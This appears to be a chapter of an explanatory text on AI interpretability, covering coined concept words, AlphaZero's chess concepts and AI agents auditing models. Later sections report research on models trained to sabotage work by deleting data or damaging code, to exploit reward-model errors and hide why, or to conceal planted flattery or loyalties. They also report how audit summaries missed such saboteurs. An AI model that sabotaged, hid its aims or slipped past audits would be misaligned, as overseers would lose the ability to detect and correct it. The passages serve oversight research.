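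People already had all seven concepts, so these results show that a coined word can stand for a known concept, but not that the method can find an unknown one. A further experiment came closer to testing that. The researchers trained a word for responses that a stronger Gemini model scores as more probable than a reference response, a property that people have no obvious way to recognise. With the word in the prompt, the model produced such responses 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt contained five examples instead. The experiment tested whether the model could use the word, but not whether a person could learn what those responses have in common.

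### Familiar labels for unfamiliar concepts

An explainer model may obscure an unfamiliar concept by giving it a familiar name. It was trained on text that people wrote, so when it has to describe briefly what some passages have in common, it will tend to pick a common word or phrase that covers most of them, even if the unit responds to a different set of passages. The model that scores the description was trained on similar text and may share this bias. Language models have trouble even with new words that people coin. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a finding that replacing one word in a sentence with a new near-synonym nearly halved the average performance of machine translation.

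Researchers can make the same mistake. In 2017 a group at OpenAI found a neuron whose activity matched the sentiment of a text reasonably well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim prefer to write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has yet identified.

To find out whether a label misses something, a researcher should look at the cases where it fails, even if its overall score is high. Suppose an explainer labels the neuron for righteous bargains "bargains", and the label correctly predicts whether the neuron is active in 180 of 200 passages. The researcher can rewrite each of the other 20 several times, changing the wording but not the situation. If the failures are noise, most will disappear. If the neuron is still inactive whenever a purchase is merely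 cheap, the failures follow a pattern, and the researcher needs a better description, or a coined word, that predicts the neuron's activity on new passages.

Plug-in evaluation tests the effect on the model's output in a similar way. One of the seven coined words made the model use the word "like" very often. The coined word closed the whole gap, but the long description closed only 32 per cent and the best synonym 5 per cent. The synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Training had started from the embedding of "single", so the model was probably describing that starting point rather than what the word had come to mean. A person could very easily understand the true concept. A mismatch can therefore show that a label is wrong, but it can't show that the right concept is unfamiliar to people, which has to be tested by trying to teach it.

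### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched it for concepts that people did not have. They criticise most interpretability research for trying to "shoehorn" machine knowledge into the knowledge that people and machines share.

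AlphaZero combines a neural network, which assesses positions, with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues selected positions where two versions of the program, one clearly stronger, chose different moves. These positions were likely to involve concepts learned late in training. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones that its search had explored. They looked for a vector that gave the chosen continuation a higher score at each step. The score is the sum of the network's activations, each multiplied by the matching number in the vector. If three activations are (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) in the chosen continuation and (0.3, 0.2, 0.4) in a rejected one, the vector (0, 1, 0) gives scores of 0.9 and 0.2. The researchers favoured vectors with few non-zero numbers. They also tested the method on themes that chess players already knew. Adding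 a theme's vector to the activations improved AlphaZero's moves in puzzles on that theme.

Many of the candidate vectors were useless, for example because they applied to only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. This student had chosen the same move as the later version in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions. It trained on some positions that illustrated the concept and took a test on others. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

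A second filter tested novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, then tried to reconstruct each concept vector from each set. They kept only the concepts they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games, which removed 27.1 per cent of those left after the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. The second filter measures novelty only indirectly, by comparing the network's activations on two sets of games, so a concept could pass even if some players already knew it.

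Four of the world's best players, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then tried to learn the concepts. Each worked on three or four of them, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

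| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a gain this large only a few times in 100. But each player's answers on one concept are related, and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The experiment also lacked a comparison group of players who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, though it had included such a comparison for the student networks. The players may have learned the concepts, or only that AlphaZero tends to play unusual moves. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose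 another.

One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, the player moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move left a weakness that made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first and two of four new ones afterwards. Results were worse for another concept, which involved valuing space over captured pieces. A player who had found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one.

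Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero often combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways and gives them different priorities, so the players may have learned new uses for old concepts. The researchers used puzzles to avoid the need for a shared language, so the players learned no new words.

### Concepts closed to human minds

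The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the filters removed nearly all the candidates before any player saw them. Some knowledge might be impossible for people to learn. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys presumably cannot grasp what an electron is, but electrons are still real. A mind may even notice a problem whose solution it cannot grasp. McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It would be puzzled by the behaviour of matter but could never think of atoms.

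McGinn's own example is consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must explain it, since the alternative is a miracle, but that people cannot discover this property by examining their own experience or by studying the brain. Introspection reveals experiences but not how they depend on the brain. A full theory would also have to explain the experiences of bats, and McGinn thinks that people could not understand such a theory without concepts of those experiences, which they cannot form.

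This argument doesn't carry over easily to neural networks. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, report that McGinn later gave a more general reason for closure, which is that people understand things as simple elements combined according to laws, and consciousness can't be understood that way. A neural network does consist of simple elements combined according to laws, so something else must make it hard to understand.

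Vlerick and Boudry's main objection is that McGinn confuses two kinds of closure. People may be unable to produce a true theory of something, or they may be able to produce one but never grasp it intuitively. McGinn claims the first but, they argue, gives evidence only for the second. Researchers could face the second kind with neural networks. They might be able to state exactly when a unit becomes active and what it adds to the output, and still have no sense of what it is about. Whether having such a theory counts as understanding depends on whether they can use it to predict what the model will do.

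Even if closed concepts exist, nobody has shown how to recognise one in a network. When people fail to understand a unit, the explainer may be poor, the unit may combine several concepts, or the people may need more examples. The player who failed to learn about space, for example, had only four puzzles to study. A stronger candidate would be a concept that one network can reliably teach another but that experts still can't learn after years of practice with good tools. Even then, a better teacher might succeed. McGinn himself calls a long history of failure suggestive but not conclusive, and Cammarata had studied InceptionV1 for thousands of hours before he saw the V shape.

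## What people gain when an AI system does the understanding

An AI system might be able to use explanations that are too long for people to read, or that rely on concepts people have not learned. People could then ask that system about a model instead of studying the explanation themselves. This does not meet the working definition of full comprehensibility, which does not allow people to take another AI system's word for an explanation. But researchers already work partly this way, and people may gain something from it even if they never fully comprehend the model.

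### From thousands of transcripts to one report

AI agents first investigate the subject model by writing prompts, reading the replies, and forming and testing guesses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how agents can also use the usual interpretability methods, such as sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery, when needed. An agent then summarises each experiment and condenses the summaries into a report. A person reads the report, asks further questions and checks some of the claims against the original records.

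Anthropic audits its new models in roughly this way before release. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts from about 700 instructions and produces about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with a model. The agent summarises each transcript, scores it for several kinds of bad behaviour, and then writes an overall report with average scores. If a transcript fills five pages, the person gets a short report instead of more than 10,000 pages.

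In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for surprising behaviour in language models and explain it. One agent investigated a mistake that Google's Gemma 3 made when describing code that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 9. The function actually picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so it returns 2 to 11. To test whether the names "max" and "min" caused the mistake, the agent changed them to "a" and "b", and the mistake then appeared in only 1 of 30 replies. A complete investigation of this kind costs one or two dollars.

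### A model that teaches its user

In that example, the agent does the work and the person receives the result. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want the person to learn more than the result. In agentic interpretability, a model takes the initiative in helping a user understand it over several turns of conversation. It works out what the user knows and where they are confused, and uses this to help them understand the model better. They compare the model to a teacher, who succeeds only if the student learns.

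A version of AlphaZero that could talk might notice that a chess player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positional play, and set puzzles that the player can just about solve with help. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had no such teacher and could not ask why a move was good.

The case for this approach is that people who learn from a model can partly keep up with it, while people who only collect its answers fall further behind. Kim and colleagues suggest testing the user on new examples. Someone who has learned a model's criteria for a good answer, for instance, should be able to predict how it will rate answers they have not discussed with it.

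Kim and colleagues' position paper uses hypothetical examples. They concede that conversation is an inefficient way to reach a complete explanation and may miss important behaviour, so they recommend other methods where safety is at stake. They also accept that models often cannot accurately explain their own behaviour. Teaching methods are hard to compare because users differ and each user's replies change the course of the lesson.

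The proposed test can miss that last problem. For example, a user who believed Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of carrying the 1 would predict all of its correct sums and still be wrong about how it adds. As a partial solution, Kim and colleagues suggest letting researchers change the model's internal parts during the conversation and compare the effects with its account. This would give them some evidence that doesn't depend on what the model says about itself.

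### Agents that look for planted flaws

Researchers can test an investigating agent by giving a model a flaw and seeing whether the agent finds it. Anthropic did this in 2025 with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit errors in a reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. The Haiku model had picked up dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and it concealed the reason for them. An agent succeeded if it discovered their common cause.

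*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the flaw in a test model 13 per cent of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first guesses, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42 per cent. If ten agents each had a 13 per cent chance and worked independently, at least one would succeed 75 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). Even when one agent succeeds, pooling can fail, because something still has to recognise which agent is right. The researchers also developed the agent on the same model they tested it on, so its success rate on other models may be lower.

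Anthropic built two other agents. One wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had named, and in 88 per cent of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other searched for anything worrying and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but people had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and had been further trained not to admit it. An agent that could only converse with the models found the behaviour about 37 per cent of the time. With the best tools, which used another model to write varied prompts, the rate rose above 50 per cent. The scoring was generous, because the agent could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. A person given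 such a list would still have to work out which guess to believe.

Tools that read the models' activations helped mainly with the easier cases. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools revealed good evidence when tested alone but did not help the agents much. The agents used them too rarely, followed false leads, or sometimes mistook the planted behaviour for an ordinary quirk.

The flawed Haiku provides better evidence for one of these tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents a natural language autoencoder, and some of the agents found the common cause without access to the training data. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, puts their success rate at 12 to 15 per cent, four to five times that of the comparison agents. But the result depended on which layer the autoencoder read. When the researchers trained one on a later layer, its descriptions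 often mentioned particular habits but never the reward model that explained them.

### Evidence lost in the summaries

An agent can also find the right evidence but leave it out of its report. Treutlein and colleagues tested Anthropic's audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work in ways such as deleting data or damaging code. The three models had not been trained to hide the sabotage. An Anthropic researcher who does this job in the company's real audits had two hours to identify them.

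The researcher classified all five models correctly. The agent's report and average scores alone revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of single transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall reports on the other two saboteurs did not mention it. The averages hid it too, because all five models, including the two harmless ones, often behaved badly in minor ways. If 10 of 2,100 transcripts show clear sabotage and score 10 for bad behaviour, while the rest average 2, the overall average is about 2.04, which is too close to 2 to stand out.

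In the invented example, the researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts that the agent had scored highest. Reading 50 transcripts at random would have given about a 21 per cent chance of seeing any of the ten that show sabotage, while reading the 50 with the highest scores would have revealed all ten, provided the agent had scored them correctly. An efficient spot-check therefore still relies on the agent's judgement of individual transcripts, even when it corrects the agent's overall report.

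Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have caught all three saboteurs without help if the harmless models had been as well behaved as the publicly released Claude model. But the saboteurs were easy to catch because they sometimes stated their aim openly.

### Explaining ordinary mistakes

Planted flaws may also be easier to explain than behaviour that arises on its own. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with mistakes like Gemma's. A predictor agent read a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated whether the change would affect the behaviour. The researchers had already tried each change, so they knew whether it did.

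The predictor did no better when it could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders, a result that held for two subject models and for predictors from three companies. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. For changes that did affect the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated a cause only 0.6 per cent of the time.

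Karvonen and colleagues think the planted flaws were easier because training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves traces in its activations that are unrelated to the prompt, so an agent can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually something in the prompt, such as the word "max", which doesn't stand out.

Researchers let the predictors only read activations, not alter them or the prompt, because altering either would amount to running the experiment. The result therefore provides little evidence about agents that can intervene. But it does suggest that an agent learns less about causes from reading a model's activations in plain English than the tests on planted flaws imply.

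### Being told and grasping why

Suppose someone asks an agent why Gemma got the function wrong, and the agent replies that the names "max" and "min" caused the error. If the agent is reliable, the person now knows the cause by testimony, as a passenger knows why the bus has stopped when the driver says a belt has snapped. To understand why the bus stopped, the passenger would need to know more, such as that the belt drives the pump that cools the engine. The passenger could then also work out that the engine would overheat if the driver carried on.

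One way to tell whether a person understands the agent's answer or has only memorised it is to ask a new question when the agent is not there. For example, would Gemma also make the mistake if the names were "upper" and "lower", or "multiplier" and "offset"? A person who has only memorised the answer about "max" and "min" can't say. A person who understands that Gemma relies on names that suggest a range will predict the mistake for the first pair but not the second, and the agent's experiments confirmed both predictions.

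The experiments also give the person a reason to trust the answer. Someone who sees the mistake drop from 26 replies in 30 to 1 in 30 no longer has to rely on the agent's reputation. But they can trust the answer without understanding it, just as an engineer can have excellent evidence that a supplier's chip works without knowing how it works.

Even a person who passes the test understands only how Gemma behaves. Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations do not cover the model's internal computation. The investigation does not show which features or circuits make Gemma rely on the names, so nobody can predict what else those components affect.

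People get most of their knowledge from others and can't reasonably be expected to understand everything they rely on. But each part of a processor has at least one engineer who understands it and could teach the others. If only an AI system understands a part of a model, no such person exists. The community has the answer and perhaps good reasons to believe it, but lacks the understanding that the working definition requires.

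The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose work Schliesser draws on, discussed a similar problem with computer simulations in 2009. He called a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for accepting its result. The process is essentially opaque to people if human nature makes that knowledge impossible. Scientists rely on simulations of the climate or of colliding galaxies even though no one could follow every step.

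Humphreys's definition covers only the elements that matter, so a person need not follow every multiplication in the explainer model. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built their agent to record every hypothesis, test and score. A reader doesn't need to know how the agent thought of a hypothesis, because a sound experiment can confirm even a lucky guess. But the reader should know whether the agent overlooked an obvious alternative or stopped testing too early, and a record of the tests it ran is only limited evidence of that.

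### When one opaque model vouches for another

Delegation can lead to a regress. People use an explainer model because they cannot understand the subject model, but the explainer is usually just as hard to understand. If they use a third model to judge whether to trust the explainer, they face the same question about the third.

The audit of the flawed Haiku relied on a long chain of AI systems. The verbalizer that described Haiku's activations began as a copy of the flawed model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the verbalizer to investigate, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the resulting reports were right. People took part at the last step, when two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted Opus's instructions until its judgments agreed with theirs.

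An explainer model might make mistakes or mislead people. Unlike the proof-checking program behind the four-colour theorem, it has no small core that a person can read to rule this out.

The most direct way to end the regress is to test the explainer's predictions on the subject. Suppose it makes 20 yes-or-no predictions about how changes to a prompt will affect the subject, and at least 18 are right. Random guessing would do that well about once in 5,000 attempts. An experiment's result is no less reliable because an opaque model suggested the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues likewise regard their data as valid whichever model ran the investigation.

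A good record on 20 predictions is a reason to trust the explainer only on similar questions. Correct predictions also don't always identify the mechanism, as Claude's account of how it adds shows. Intervening on the internal parts is a stricter test, but in the XOR network several explanations still fit the results.

People can also compare the answers of several explainers. Suppose two explainers each answer 20 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, both are right 64 per cent of the time and both are wrong 4 per cent of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong only about 6 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the error rate when they agree is still 20 per cent. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so the actual rate is probably between these two figures.

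An independent explainer may also be worse at the job. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions of its own features scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to reference descriptions. A much larger Llama model scored 64, or 74 if it was first taught to match its activations to the smaller model's. Much of the advantage may therefore come from using the same internal format. In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, however, a model trained on data about another model predicted that model's behaviour as well as it could predict its own. People may therefore lose little by using an independent explainer to predict behaviour, but perhaps more by using one to describe internal features.

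A third reply is that some claims are much easier to check than to find. The verbalizer led Anthropic's researchers to the faulty training examples behind Claude's Russian replies, and they could then read the examples themselves without having to trust the verbalizer. Karvonen and colleagues add that Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour, without any interpretability tool. This counts against the verbalizer's usefulness in that case, but it supports the point that a guess can come from any source if people can check it.

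Some claims are hard to check even after the evidence has been found. The agents in AuditBench sometimes saw the planted behaviour but failed to recognise its importance, and Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that verifying evidence was harder for the agents than finding it. A single faulty training example is easy to recognise, but deciding that a slightly too cheerful reply is part of a hidden pattern takes many comparisons.

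### Answers that people have to take on trust

Leaving the understanding to an AI system works best when people can observe the answer to their question. They can check whether changing a prompt removes a mistake, whether a training set contains a certain kind of example, or whether a proposed circuit reproduces the model's output on a given input. An agent can also show that a model has a serious flaw. For example, a person can see that something is wrong by reading a transcript in which the model disables a safety monitor.

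Someone who reads a report that a model has no serious flaws has to trust that the agents looked in the right places and that the summaries kept what they found. Tests with planted flaws give some idea of how far to trust them. In AuditBench, agents miss nearly half of the flaws even with ten guesses and the best tools, so it isn't very reassuring when they find nothing. They may do better or worse on flaws that nobody planted.

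People also have to rely on trust when they ask about a state of the model they can't observe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could show that their measure of whether Claude suspects a test rises and falls as it should, but not whether that suspicion caused any particular reply. Karvonen and colleagues point out that developers use interpretability tools mostly for questions like this, whose answers can't be checked any other way. They suggest testing the tools on similar questions with known answers, since a good record on those could justify some trust on the rest. The three tools they tested do not yet have such a record.
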